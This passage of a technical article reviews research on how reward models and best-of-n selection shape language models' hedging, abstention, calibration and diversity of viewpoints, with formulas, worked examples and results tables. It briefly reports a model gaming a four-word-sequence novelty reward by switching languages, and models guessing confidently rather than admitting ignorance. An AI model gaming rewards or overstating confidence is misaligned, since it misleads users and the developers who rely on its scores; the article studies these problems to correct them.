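For Skywork-Llama-8B, this reduced the accuracy lost through hedging from 27.1 points to 0.8. Hedged wrong answers now beat plain wrong ones 60% of the time, up from 5%. The corrected model preferred the plain version of a right answer 65% of the time on questions it had judged correctly and 39% of the time on the others, a distinction it had not made before. Average accuracy on RewardBench2, a general test of reward models, stayed at 70.1%.

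A similar correction for stated confidence was less reliable. At full strength, it doubled the correlation between preferred confidence and correctness in one reward model but reduced it from 0.35 to 0.13 in Skywork-Llama-8B, apparently because it also removed useful information. Fein and colleagues didn't train a language model with the corrected scores. They tried best-of-64 selection with a correction for answer length but not with the hedging correction, so the hedging correction's effect on selected answers is unknown.

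Leng and colleagues did train language models, using PPO. In one method, they first taught the reward model to prefer high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. Compared with ordinary PPO, this lowered ECE on grade-school mathematics by 6.44 points for Llama-3-8B and raised accuracy by 2.73 points. Their other method leaves the reward model alone. It removes the stated confidence $s$ from the answer, obtains a score $\hat r$ for what remains, and adjusts that score afterwards:

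$$r=\hat r+2\,(\hat r-\bar r)(s-0.5),$$

where $\bar r$ is a running average of recent scores. Suppose that average is 1. An answer with a score of 2 ends up with 2.8 if it states 90% confidence and 1.6 if it states 30%. For an answer with a score of 0, the order reverses, with −0.8 for stating 90% and 0.4 for stating 30%.

This adjustment should also work with best-of-n selection. When all the candidates for a hard question score below average, the less confident of two otherwise equal answers ranks higher. But the formula uses the reward model's score as a stand-in for correctness, so a persuasive wrong answer with a high score still gets a larger reward if it states high confidence.

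### Paying for "I don't know"

When a checker knows the right answers, developers can reward abstaining directly. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, gave a model 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and $-\lambda$ for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, answering earns $p-\lambda(1-p)$ on average, so it pays only when

$$p>\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

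If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1 and admitting ignorance earns 0, answering scores better on average than admitting ignorance only when the chance of being right is above 50%. If a wrong answer loses 10 points, that threshold rises to 91%. The usual reward gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else, so even a wild guess never scores worse than admitting ignorance.

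They trained Qwen3.5-4B on difficult competition mathematics with reinforcement learning, not on selected samples:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Right | Wrong | Right, among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | 93.3% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.75% | 95.8% |

A small penalty nearly halved the wrong answers and reduced right answers by only one percentage point. The larger penalty had a bigger drawback, because the model declined to answer about a third of the problems. On logic puzzles with a smaller model, a penalty of 1 reduced wrong answers from about 15% to below 2%, and the model abstained far more often on hard puzzles than on easy ones. With a penalty of 20, the model stopped answering altogether.

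Simply telling a model about the penalty works much less well. Mohamadi and colleagues did this with 11 leading models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, and set the penalty as high as 100. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time, even with error rates above 10%. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* instead gave eight open models a minimum confidence for answering. Raising this minimum from 50% to 90% changed their abstention rates by −0.6 to +4.8 percentage points.

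Best-of-n selection would undermine this reward for the same reason that it undermines rewards for accurate confidence. Suppose a model abstains on half of its attempts at a question and is right on 20% of the others. With any penalty above 0.25, reinforcement learning would favour abstaining. But best-of-n selection keeps a right answer whenever one appears, which happens 34% of the time with four candidates and 81% with 16. The share of abstentions among the winners would rise from 50% to 63% at n = 4 but fall to 19% at n = 16. Increasing the penalty would not change these shares, because a right answer would still rank first, an abstention second and a wrong answer last.

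A developer who trains on selected samples could instead decide how much doubt to express on each question before choosing an answer. R-Tuning, as *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) describes it, takes a similar approach by first checking whether the starting model answers each training question correctly. The training text then gives the reference answer, followed by "I am sure" if the model was right and "I am unsure" if it was wrong. Unlike rejection sampling with a checker, R-Tuning also trains on the questions the model got wrong.

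### Matching words to confidence

Many questions call for a hedged answer, which falls between abstaining and answering with full confidence. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) trained models to choose hedges that match how consistent their answers are. They drew ten answers to each of 5,654 factual questions and, for each answer, calculated the share of the other answers that did not contradict it. They then assigned a word to each share, such as "likely" for 55% to 70% and "certain" for anything above 90%. Another model wrote that word into the answer, and they fine-tuned the original model on the rewritten answers.

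The method trains the model to imitate its own samples without selecting among them. All ten answers stay in the training data, so the model learns to describe its uncertainty without being pushed towards any one answer. A faithfulness score of 0.5 means that the wording is unrelated to how consistent the model's answers are, and 1 means a perfect match. OLMo 2 13B rose from 0.52 to 0.78, compared with 0.58 when it was only asked to express uncertainty. Accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 points, depending on the questions. Some of the resulting sentences are odd, such as one that names a person as "unlikely" to have directed the film in question.

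Wording that faithfully reflects a model's consistency is only as informative as that consistency. In the earlier example of training on majority answers, the model came to repeat its answers 99.9% of the time, although only 60% were right. This method would teach such a model to express certainty about nearly all of them. A developer who combines this method with best-of-n distillation should therefore measure consistency in the reference model, before selection narrows its answers. The scorer in any later round must also not penalise hedges, or selection will remove them again.

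Prompting alone can make a model's hedges match its accuracy more closely. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, converted hedges into numbers with a small model trained on human ratings. Asking GPT-5 mini to hedge when uncertain reduced its ECE on a set of hard factual questions from 0.48 to 0.34, which is still poor. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on suitably hedged answers also improved its calibration and its ability to separate right answers from wrong ones.

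Even a model with well-calibrated probabilities can mislead readers when it puts them into words. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, gave nine models, including GPT-5.4, numerical predictions and asked them to pick a description from a fixed list, such as "likely" or "very unlikely". The models usually made the same choice for identical inputs, but their choices did not follow the order of the numbers well, even when the prompt stated the key figures outright.

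### How often leading models guess

Current models differ greatly in their willingness to admit ignorance. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark of specialist factual knowledge from an independent testing firm, reports what it calls the hallucination rate:

$$\frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers}+\text{partial answers}+\text{questions not attempted}}.$$

A model's hallucination rate is how often it gives a wrong answer when it can't give a right one. In early November 2026, the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, and a net score of 46. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so Claude Fable 5.1 must have been wrong on about 22% of questions, which makes its hallucination rate about 69%.

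By the same arithmetic, Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 implies that it got about 59% of questions right and 5% wrong. The more cautious Gemini therefore gave about 9 fewer right answers per 100 questions than Claude Fable 5.1, but also about 17 fewer wrong ones. Which is preferable depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

The guessing rate can also change quickly from one version to the next. It fell by 38 percentage points between Gemini 3 Pro and its successor, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. So modern training doesn't inevitably produce overconfidence, even in the most capable models. The benchmark can't show why models differ, because it compares finished models whose developers may have used different data, rewards and selection methods. Google invented BOND, but we can't infer anything about best-of-n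 distillation from a low rate for Gemini 4 without knowing whether Google used it there and what the scorer rewarded.

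## Do style and viewpoint converge?

Selection can affect any feature that a reward model consistently scores higher or lower, including hedging, tone, plot and opinion. It can also make different models more alike. If two companies' reward models score the same features higher, selection will push both companies' models in the same direction, even if the companies never exchange data.

### Familiar text scores higher

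Raters seem to prefer text that feels familiar. *Verbalized Sampling*, a paper on a prompting method of that name, calls this typicality bias. It cites psychological findings that people like what they have seen before and judge easily read text to be truer and better. The paper measures how typical an answer is by its log probability under a base model, and treats the reward as true quality plus a bonus for typicality:

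$$r(y)=r_{\rm true}(y)+\alpha\log\pi_{\rm ref}(y).$$

The researchers estimated the weight $\alpha$ using HelpSteer, a collection of answers with separate human ratings for correctness and helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. The more typical answer tended to have the higher helpfulness rating, with $\alpha$ at 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B to measure typicality and 0.65 using GLM 4.5. Moving an answer from one standard deviation less typical than the other answer in its pair to one standard deviation more typical raised its predicted chance of the higher rating by 17 to 19 percentage points.

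Equally correct answers can still differ in quality. A clear, complete answer may be both more typical and more helpful, so $\alpha$ could include some real quality. A second test suggests that the bias is mild. Five base models without preference tuning assigned higher probability to the preferred answer in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs, depending on the model and the collection. Collecting more ratings would not help much, because a tendency that most raters share doesn't average out. Skobelev and colleagues also note that the bias persists as preference data grows.

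Under RLHF with a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, typicality bias raises the reference model's probabilities to a power greater than 1:

$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_{\rm ref}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\rm true}(y)}{\beta}\right).$$

Suppose a model knows three equally good jokes about coffee and tells them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. The estimate $\alpha=0.57$ comes from the average log probability per token, but the formula uses the total for the whole answer, so $\alpha$ has to be divided by the answer's length. For jokes of 20 tokens and $\beta=0.1$, the power is then about 1.3, and the most common joke rises from 50% to 55%. Without this adjustment, the power would be 6.7 and the most common joke would rise to 97%, which overstates the effect.

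Best-of-n selection can amplify the same small bias much more, because it depends only on how the reward model ranks the samples. If the three jokes' scores differ only because of typicality, the most common joke is selected 94% of the time at n = 4, the second 6% and the third 0.2%. Random errors in the reward model's scores would weaken this effect.

Some shared habits come from the training texts rather than raters. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), Hamilton and Mimno traced a stock story about a character named Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data. A recurring name in a model's fiction is therefore not, by itself, evidence of selection.

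### How similar are answers to open questions?

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured how similar answers were within each model and between models. They collected about 26,000 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and had each model answer 100 of them 50 times each, at a temperature of 1. The main results cover 25 finished models with different training histories, so the study can't separate the effect of selection from the effects of other training.

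When a single model answered the same request several times, the average embedding similarity between its answers exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between two different models, the average was 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Two models from Alibaba's Qwen family wrote an identical motto for a social media page about success and wealth. Combining several models therefore doesn't guarantee varied answers.

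Answers to unrelated requests had a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2, but Jiang and colleagues caution that this is only a reference for the scale. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that a fair comparison needs answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Using answers from 43 of the original study's models, they found that such pairs have a median similarity of about 0.7, and that 20% to 32% of them exceed 0.8, depending on how they identified different ideas. In the original study, 61% of all pairs of answers to the same request exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. Pairs of answers to the same request are therefore more similar overall than pairs that express different ideas, but the gap is much smaller than the comparison with unrelated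 answers suggests.

The study's best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues plotted the answers and saw two prominent groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 label the comparisons in 2,150 answers from the 43 models, and found rivers in 90% and weaving in 3%. In 750 answers from 15 newer models, rivers appeared in 81% and weavers in 14%, alongside many rarer images. The models therefore had one dominant metaphor rather than two, which suggests little variety, but time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested.

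Neither study shows whether people would give more varied answers than language models. The river is an ancient metaphor for time, and many people would choose it too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison, but suspected that models had written most of the submissions.

Alternatives may also remain available when one answer dominates. When the prompt asked for the work of a poet known for startling imagery, one measure of embedding variety more than tripled. But the effective number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance.

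Jiang and colleagues also tested the scorers by having 25 people rate each of 750 answers and compare each of 500 pairs. Reward models agreed less with the average human rating when answers were of similar quality or when people disagreed about them. Part of that drop is a statistical artefact, though, because correlations shrink when the items differ less, even if the scorer is just as accurate.

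### How a 60% majority becomes 98%

People can disagree about an opinion without anyone being mistaken, but an ordinary reward model gives each answer a single score. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answers in favour of compulsory voting, 40% prefer answers against it, and the reference model argues each side half the time.

To match the raters' 60–40 split, the reward model learns a score gap of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4055. RLHF with a KL penalty of weight 0.1 then multiplies the odds of the majority view by $e^{0.4055/0.1}$, or about 58, which raises its share of answers from 50% to 98%.

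Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) derive the general rule in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*. If a share $p(y)$ of raters prefers answer $y$ to its only alternative, the ideal model under RLHF or DPO is

$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_{\rm ref}(y)\,p(y)^{1/\beta}.$$

They treat this as a problem in social choice theory, which studies how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions. Proportional representation would give each view a share of answers equal to its support. But developers typically set $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises that support to a power between 10 and 100.

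As with lists and paragraphs, best-of-4 selection gives the majority view 94% if the reward model always ranks it higher, whatever the size of the majority. The size would matter if people chose the winners themselves:

| Raters who favour the majority view | RLHF, $\beta=0.1$ | Best of 4, ranked by a reward model | Best of 4, each winner chosen by one random rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 60% | 94% | 51% |
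| 60% | 98% | 94% | 59% |
| 80% | 99.9999% | 94% | 76% |

The last column assumes that each rater picks an answer they agree with whenever one is available. The minority then keeps roughly its share, so the loss comes from combining all the raters into one fixed ranking, not from choosing among four candidates. The 94% in the first row is a worst case, because the reward model's gap for a 51% majority would be only 0.04, and differences in style could easily outweigh it.

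*When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) shows minorities disappearing when models train on selected samples, though it uses simple statistical distributions instead of language. When each round replaced the old data with selected new samples, the smaller component of a mixture vanished at sample sizes of 100 and 300, and almost vanished at 500. Keeping data from earlier rounds made the process more stable, but selection still reduced the smaller component's share.

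### Separating variety from loyalty to the reference model

Slocum and colleagues trace the exaggerated majority to the KL penalty, which combines two quantities:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\rm ref})=H(\pi,\pi_{\rm ref})-H(\pi).$$

The cross-entropy $H(\pi,\pi_{\rm ref})$ is low when the model gives answers that are likely under the reference model. The entropy $H(\pi)$ has the same weight, so a developer who loosens the tie to the reference model also weakens the incentive for variety. Soft Preference Learning, the remedy that Slocum and colleagues propose, gives entropy its own weight $\eta$ and maximises

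$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]+\eta\,H(\pi)-\beta\,H(\pi,\pi_{\rm ref}).$$

For two possible answers, the ideal model is then

$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_{\rm ref}(y)^{\beta/\eta}\,p(y)^{1/\eta}.$$

With Soft Preference Learning at $\eta=1$ and an evenly split reference model, a 60% majority gets 60% of the answers. Ordinary RLHF with $\beta=1$ would also produce this split, but it would preserve any bias in the reference model. If the reference model argued the majority's side 10% of the time, RLHF with $\beta=1$ would raise this to 14%, while Soft Preference Learning with $\eta=1$ and $\beta=0.1$ would raise it to 55%.

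The experiments used a version of DPO with Mistral 7B, without best-of-n selection. Soft Preference Learning offered a better trade-off between quality and variety than raising the temperature of an ordinary DPO model, which soon made the model produce nonsense words. On the hardest grade-school mathematics problems, it outperformed ordinary DPO by 10% at 128 attempts per problem, but DPO did better on easy and medium problems.

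Full proportionality was not the best setting in practice, because quality fell when the entropy weight was high. Slocum and colleagues suggest that some disagreement between raters is error, not a difference of opinion. In the preference data for their chat experiments, raters disagreed 37% of the time, and other researchers attribute much of this to noise. When disagreement is error, giving the majority extra weight works like a vote that corrects individual mistakes.

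### Reviews, programs and simulated people

Comparing models' outputs with human-written text directly tests whether models narrow the range of opinion. Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2025), in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, define generative monoculture as a narrower spread of some attribute in a model's outputs than in the human texts it probably learned from. They took ten Goodreads reviews of each of 742 books and had five models write up to ten reviews per book. Across books, the average sentiment of the human reviews ranged from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). For Llama 2-Chat, most averages were above 0.85, so even books that had divided their readers received favourable reviews.

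Llama 2-Chat's training combined rejection sampling fine-tuning with PPO, so this result is more relevant to best-of-n distillation than most, but it can't show which stage made the model so positive.

Wu and colleagues also compared human solutions to 100 easy programming problems with solutions by GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. GPT-4's correct solutions used a narrower range of algorithms than the human ones, but the models' programs were more often correct and efficient, which is what most users want. The main drawback is that companies relying on the same model may share the same security flaws. Uniformity has less benefit for opinions, and a student who asks about a controversial book may never encounter the case against it. Changing the temperature, the sampling method or the prompt did not solve the lack of diversity.

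Uniform answers are a particular problem for researchers who want to use language models in place of survey respondents. *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2025) tested ten open models on two tasks with existing human data. In one, people had chosen the colour that best matched a word, such as "chalk" or "obligation", from 88 options. Each person did this twice per word, so researchers could distinguish people who change their minds from people who consistently differ from one another. In the other, people had judged which of two animals or politicians was more similar to a third.

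Murthy and colleagues simulated individuals by varying the temperature or the prompt. No model matched the variation between people in the colour task, and only a few models without preference tuning matched it in the similarity task. In the colour task, models trained with human or AI-generated preferences varied no more than their counterparts without that training, except for the Gemma models when the researchers varied the temperature. Adding unrelated, shuffled text to the prompt increased variety more than giving the model a persona.

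A model may still be able to describe a range of answers that it no longer produces. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that models asked to choose evenly among several options gave the same one in more than 94% of calls. On some tasks, the favoured option led by more than 14 nats, or odds of over a million to one. At a temperature of 2, the odds would still be over a thousand to one. A researcher simulating a survey may therefore learn more by asking the model for the percentages than by sampling it many times.

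### Can a model still take the other side?

A model that gives the majority view by default could still serve people in the minority if it adopted their view on request. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) tests whether models keep this ability after one-sided training. It distinguishes default collapse, where a model's answers concentrate on one perspective when the user doesn't specify any, from steerability loss, where the model stops following instructions to adopt another perspective.

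The study used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable options, such as planning a trip in detail or leaving it open. The options represent opposite poles of six cultural-value dimensions from the work of the psychologist Geert Hofstede:

- acceptance of hierarchy;
- individualism or collectivism;
- avoidance of uncertainty;
- competitive achievement or quality of life;
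- long-term or short-term thinking;
- indulgence or restraint.

For each of the 12 poles, the researchers trained a separate copy of a model to prefer that pole. They used supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, with separate runs of DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama 3.1. None of the runs used best-of-n selection, since the answers came from the question set. They tested the models on 1,536 questions held out of training, including all those about work and family. A question counted as steerable only if the model took whichever side it was instructed to take.

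The models' default answers shifted first, favoring the side they were trained toward on nearly all test questions after only a small fraction of the first pass of supervised fine-tuning. Their steerability, or ability to take the opposite side on request, declined later. Both effects also appeared with DPO and RLHF, and extended to questions about work and family. Steerability fell further when the KL penalty was weaker. A developer who monitored only default answers would see little change while steerability declined.

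Steering may have failed because the model could identify the option that fits the requested view but refused to choose it, or because it no longer recognised that option. To find out which, Dierking and colleagues asked the models which option expressed a given pole, without asking them to adopt it. Recognition often declined at about the same rate as steerability, and on most questions where steering failed, the model also failed to recognise the right option. Refusal explained only a small share of the steering failures.

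Much of the loss was reversible. The researchers briefly trained the final Llama models, whose recognition and steerability were both near zero, to identify the option that matched each pole. Both abilities rose above 90% on the test questions, while the models largely kept their one-sided defaults. This doesn't prove that losing recognition caused the loss of steerability, because the prompts for the two tasks had similar wording and practice on one may have helped with the other.

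The multiple-choice format may also exaggerate the loss. When the models answered in their own words, steerability fell later in training, and some models that no longer chose the opposing option could still argue for it. In some runs, training also left little probability on the letters A and B, which makes comparing them less reliable. But the format can't explain the whole effect, because steerability eventually fell in free-form answers too.

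Best-of-n distillation may be less damaging at first because its training data is less one-sided. In the voting example, 6% of the best-of-4 winners still express the minority view. But after a second perfect round with the same reward model, only about one winner in 65,000 does, making the data almost as one-sided as the data in this study.

### When is a narrow default acceptable?

A narrow default can be intended and useful. Someone who asks for a recipe usually wants one good recipe. Dierking and colleagues accept that an assistant might suggest a dish with meat by default, as long as it switches when the user turns out to be vegan. Post-training is also meant to make good behaviour reliable, which necessarily makes a model's answers more uniform.

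This defence depends on users being able to override the default. The recognition training shows that a developer can restore that ability while largely keeping the default. The defence is weaker when users don't realise there is anything to override. A student who has only seen praise for a novel may not think to ask for its critics' arguments.

For questions where several views should appear by default, Dierking and colleagues propose setting the mix directly. The developer chooses a target share $q(s)$ for each perspective $s$ and adds a penalty of weight $\lambda$ for departing from it. If ordinary RLHF would give the perspective a share $p_{\rm RLHF}(s)$, the ideal share becomes

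$$p(s)\propto p_{\rm RLHF}(s)^{\beta/(\beta+\lambda)}\,q(s)^{\lambda/(\beta+\lambda)}.$$

In the voting example, RLHF gives the majority view a 98% share with $\beta=0.1$. With a target of 60%, its share falls to 90% at $\lambda=0.1$ and 68% at $\lambda=0.9$. Answers within each perspective keep the relative probabilities that RLHF gave them, so the model still favours the arguments with the highest rewards on each side.

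The practical version, stance-distribution matching, relies on AI judges. One judge identifies prompts that involve the chosen dimension, and another rates the model's answers on a scale between that dimension's two poles. Training then moves the combined ratings from all these prompts towards the target mix. In two preliminary tests with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, rewards pushed the model's default on one dimension towards the favoured pole, while its default on a second dimension moved closer to the target.

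Because the method combines ratings across prompts, a model could meet a 60–40 target by always taking one side on 60% of questions and the other on 40%. Dierking and colleagues consider the overall mix the more natural goal, since varying the answer to a single question matters less in ordinary use. But everyone who asked about compulsory voting could still get the same opinion.

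## Can selection be changed so that variety survives?

A developer can protect variety when choosing the winners, scoring the candidates, training on the winners, preparing the earlier training data or prompting the finished model. Researchers have proved that some variety survives repeated rounds when the developer mixes in reference data or alternates between two scorers. Most of the remedies below lack such proofs, but researchers have tried them on modern language models.

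### Choosing winners that differ

Ordinary selection keeps the highest-scoring answer even if a much rarer one scores nearly as well. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the rarer answer priority. Its method, DivPO, sets a margin equal to a chosen share $\rho$ of the gap between the highest and lowest scores. Answers within that margin of the highest score form one group, and answers within that margin of the lowest score form another. DivPO picks the most unusual answer from the top group and the most ordinary one from the bottom group, then trains on the pair with DPO. An answer can count as unusual because the model gives it a low probability, its words are rare among the candidates, or another language model rates it the most different.

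Here are five candidates for the question "Why do cats purr?", with invented scores and probabilities:

| Answer | Score | Chance in a single draw |
|---|---|---|
| Long bulleted list of explanations, stated as fact | 1.6 | 30% |
| Shorter bulleted list, stated as fact | 1.5 | 20% |
| "Nobody is sure, as cats purr when content but also when injured" | 1.1 | 5% |
| "It may help their bones heal" | 0.7 | 10% |
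| "Because they are happy" | 0.4 | 35% |

Best-of-5 selection keeps the long list. With $\rho$ at 30%, the top group starts at 1.24 and contains only the two lists, so DivPO keeps the shorter one. With $\rho$ at 50%, the group starts at 1.0, and DivPO keeps the hedged answer because it is the rarest. In both cases, the rejected answer is "Because they are happy".

One weakness of the rule is that the worst candidate's score affects the cutoff for the top group. If the answer about bones were gibberish with a score of −3, the cutoff at $\rho=30\%$ would be 0.22, and even "Because they are happy" would qualify.

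Lanchantin and colleagues first had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct invent people, each with a name, birthplace and occupation. They measured diversity as the number of distinct values divided by the number of valid outputs. When each method drew fresh answers throughout training, this share averaged 8.5% after ordinary DPO and 54.1% after DivPO, with almost no difference in quality. Training and testing used the same single prompt, so the result shows little about new prompts.

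In a second task, the model listed five keywords for a story with a given title. At $\rho=30\%$, DivPO's keywords were 74.6% more varied than DPO's, and their reward score was 6.4% lower. The gain in variety shrank when the untrained Llama model turned the keywords into full stories. Stories based on DivPO's keywords had 15% more distinct words than those based on DPO's.

The same task provides one of the few measurements of variety after best-of-n distillation. For each title, one comparison model imitated the keyword list that a reward model ranked best out of 100. Stories based on its keywords had 8% fewer distinct words than stories based on the untrained model's keywords. The keywords probably lost more variety than the stories did, because DPO also reduced distinct words in the stories by about 8% but reduced keyword variety by about 35%.

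DIVE applies a similar idea to repeated rounds. Qin, Liu and Liu (2025), in *DIVE*, had Mistral 7B write 10 or 50 solutions to each mathematics problem per round, and sorted them into right and wrong. They added the solutions from all earlier rounds, much as Meta did for Llama 2, and removed extreme outliers. They then built the training set one solution at a time, always adding the one that increased its variety most. Training combined DPO with imitation of the correct solutions. These are the results with 50 solutions per problem, from each method's best round out of six:

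| | GSM8K, ordinary rounds | GSM8K, DIVE | MATH, ordinary rounds | MATH, DIVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding distance between correct solutions | 0.106 | 0.152 | 0.228 | 0.273 |
| Pass@1 | 71.8% | 72.2% | 18.6% | 19.4% |
| Pass@50 | 97.5% | 97.2% | 60.6% | 58.6% |

Variety declined from round to round under the ordinary method but not under DIVE. DIVE also increased variety on measures it had not used for selection, such as the number of different chains of equations. But pass@50 did not rise, so the extra variety didn't help the model solve more problems.

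Keeping old solutions also requires less sampling. With ten new solutions per round, the pool reaches 60 per problem by the sixth round. Replacing the whole pool each round with new solutions, while letting it grow at the same rate, would take 210 solutions per problem in total, and Qin and colleagues found that it preserved less variety.

### Scoring novelty

A developer can instead leave the selection rule alone and change the scores. DARLING, the method of Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, multiplies each answer's reward by the share of other answers in its group that differ from it in meaning:

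$$r'(y_i)=r(y_i)\times\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\ne i}d(y_i,y_j),$$

where $d$ is 1 if a classifier judges the two answers to be different and 0 otherwise. Li and colleagues used this reward in reinforcement learning on 10,000 real user prompts, with eight answers per prompt. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they compared it with GRPO and DivPO:

| | Distinct answers per prompt | Win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 |
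|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.28 | 31.9% |
| GRPO | 2.08 | 48.7% |
| DivPO | 4.34 | 43.5% |
| DARLING | 5.49 | 55.2% |

DARLING also omits a step in which GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within each group. It produced only 3.35 distinct answers when that step was restored. Removing the step from ordinary GRPO raised its number of distinct answers only to 2.28, so the novelty reward was also needed. On competition mathematics with Qwen3-4B, DARLING reached a pass@1 of 26.9%, compared with 23.4% for GRPO, and a pass@128 of 61.0%, compared with 53.4%.

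The main drawback is that the classifier needs training data from people or a larger model. Li and colleagues tried replacing the classifier with a count of unusual four-word sequences. On mathematics, the model exploited this measure by switching languages or commenting on how hard the problem was.

They didn't test best-of-n selection, but the effect of multiplying by novelty is easy to calculate. Suppose lists score 1.6 and paragraphs 1.1. Ordinary best-of-4 selection almost eliminates paragraphs in two rounds. With the novelty multiplier, a lone paragraph among three lists keeps its full score, while each list keeps only a third of its own, so the paragraph wins. Lists win in the other mixed groups. If lists have a share $p$ before a round, their share afterwards is

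$$p^4+6p^2(1-p)^2+4p(1-p)^3.$$

With perfect learning, repeated rounds settle at about 62% lists. This protection is fragile because it depends on the zero point of the scores, which is arbitrary, since reward models learn only differences between scores. Subtracting 1 from every score doesn't change ordinary selection, but here a list would keep a third of 0.6, or 0.2, which beats the paragraph's 0.1.

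Inverse probability scaling, proposed in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, divides the reward for an outcome $o$ by its frequency $\hat p(o)$ in the group:

$$\tilde r(o)=\frac{r(o)}{\max(\hat p(o),\varepsilon)}.$$

The constant $\varepsilon$ keeps very rare outcomes from getting enormous rewards. In theory, each outcome ends up with a share proportional to its reward. Two equally rewarded methods that start at 75% and 25% would therefore move to 50% each, whereas a KL penalty would preserve the original split.

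The experiments used reinforcement learning on three kinds of puzzle for which the researchers knew every valid answer. Trained models found the following shares of the valid answers:

| | GRPO | GRPO with inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16% | 44% |
| Three-dimensional structures | 32% | 90% |
| Logical rules | 10% | 61% |

Results depended on the settings. On the causal graphs, the share ranged from 18% to 44% across different group sizes and values of $\varepsilon$.

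Proportional shares can also hurt quality. If one excellent answer has a reward of 1 and 20 mediocre answers have 0.2 each, the excellent one gets only 20% of the probability. A pass/fail checker avoids this by giving wrong answers a reward of zero. The method also needs outcomes that can recur. Essays sampled together are all different texts, so dividing by frequency changes nothing unless a classifier first groups them by content.

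*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes a newer method, MoDA, that rewards novelty only in answers that meet a minimum quality. The model answers each prompt in six roles, identified only by number. An answer earns a reward for its distance from the most similar of the other five, but only if it passes a threshold based on the starting model's answers to the same prompt. With Qwen3-8B, embedding distance was 0.482, compared with 0.274 for the strongest DivPO version, and average accuracy on general tests was 7 points higher. Users who want one ordinary answer can leave out the role.

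### Changing the training

Dang and colleagues, who found that repeated imitation of fixed solutions narrowed a model's reasoning, also tested a remedy called WiSE-FT. It averages the weights of an early and a late version of the model:

$$w=\tfrac12\,w_{\rm early}+\tfrac12\,w_{\rm late}.$$

The early version usually came from the end of the first pass over the data. On grade-school mathematics, the averaged Gemma-2-2B had higher pass@1 and pass@k than the late version alone. On harder problems, it did 5% to 7% better when a reward model or majority vote chose among several answers. Raising the temperature also increased variety but reduced the accuracy of single answers. Reinforcement learning that started from the averaged model also reached higher accuracy with less data.

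A developer could average the weights of the models from before and after a round of best-of-n distillation. This is the easiest remedy to apply, since it requires only a saved copy of the earlier model. Dang and colleagues tested weight averaging on models that imitated fixed solutions, not the best of their own samples. Averaging weights doesn't average the models' probabilities, so it lacks the guarantee that comes from mixing reference data into training.

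Another option is to make variety the goal and quality the constraint. Pan, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity*, look for the distribution with the highest entropy whose average reward is at least that of ordinary RLHF. The solution of their method, QEMPO, is

$$\pi(y)\propto e^{\lambda r(y)}.$$

The reference model no longer affects the probabilities, so equally rewarded answers become equally likely. Algebra and geometry would move from 75% and 25% to equal shares. A nonsense answer that the reward model overrates would also become as likely as a good answer with the same score, since nothing keeps the model close to fluent text. A second version, QEMPO-KL, keeps the reference model but raises its probabilities to a power below 1. With a power of one half, algebra would get 63%.

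When trained on a fixed set of preference pairs, QEMPO improved variety over an RLHF baseline for all four models tested, without lowering quality:

| | Variety, RLHF | Variety, QEMPO | Quality out of 10, RLHF | Quality out of 10, QEMPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
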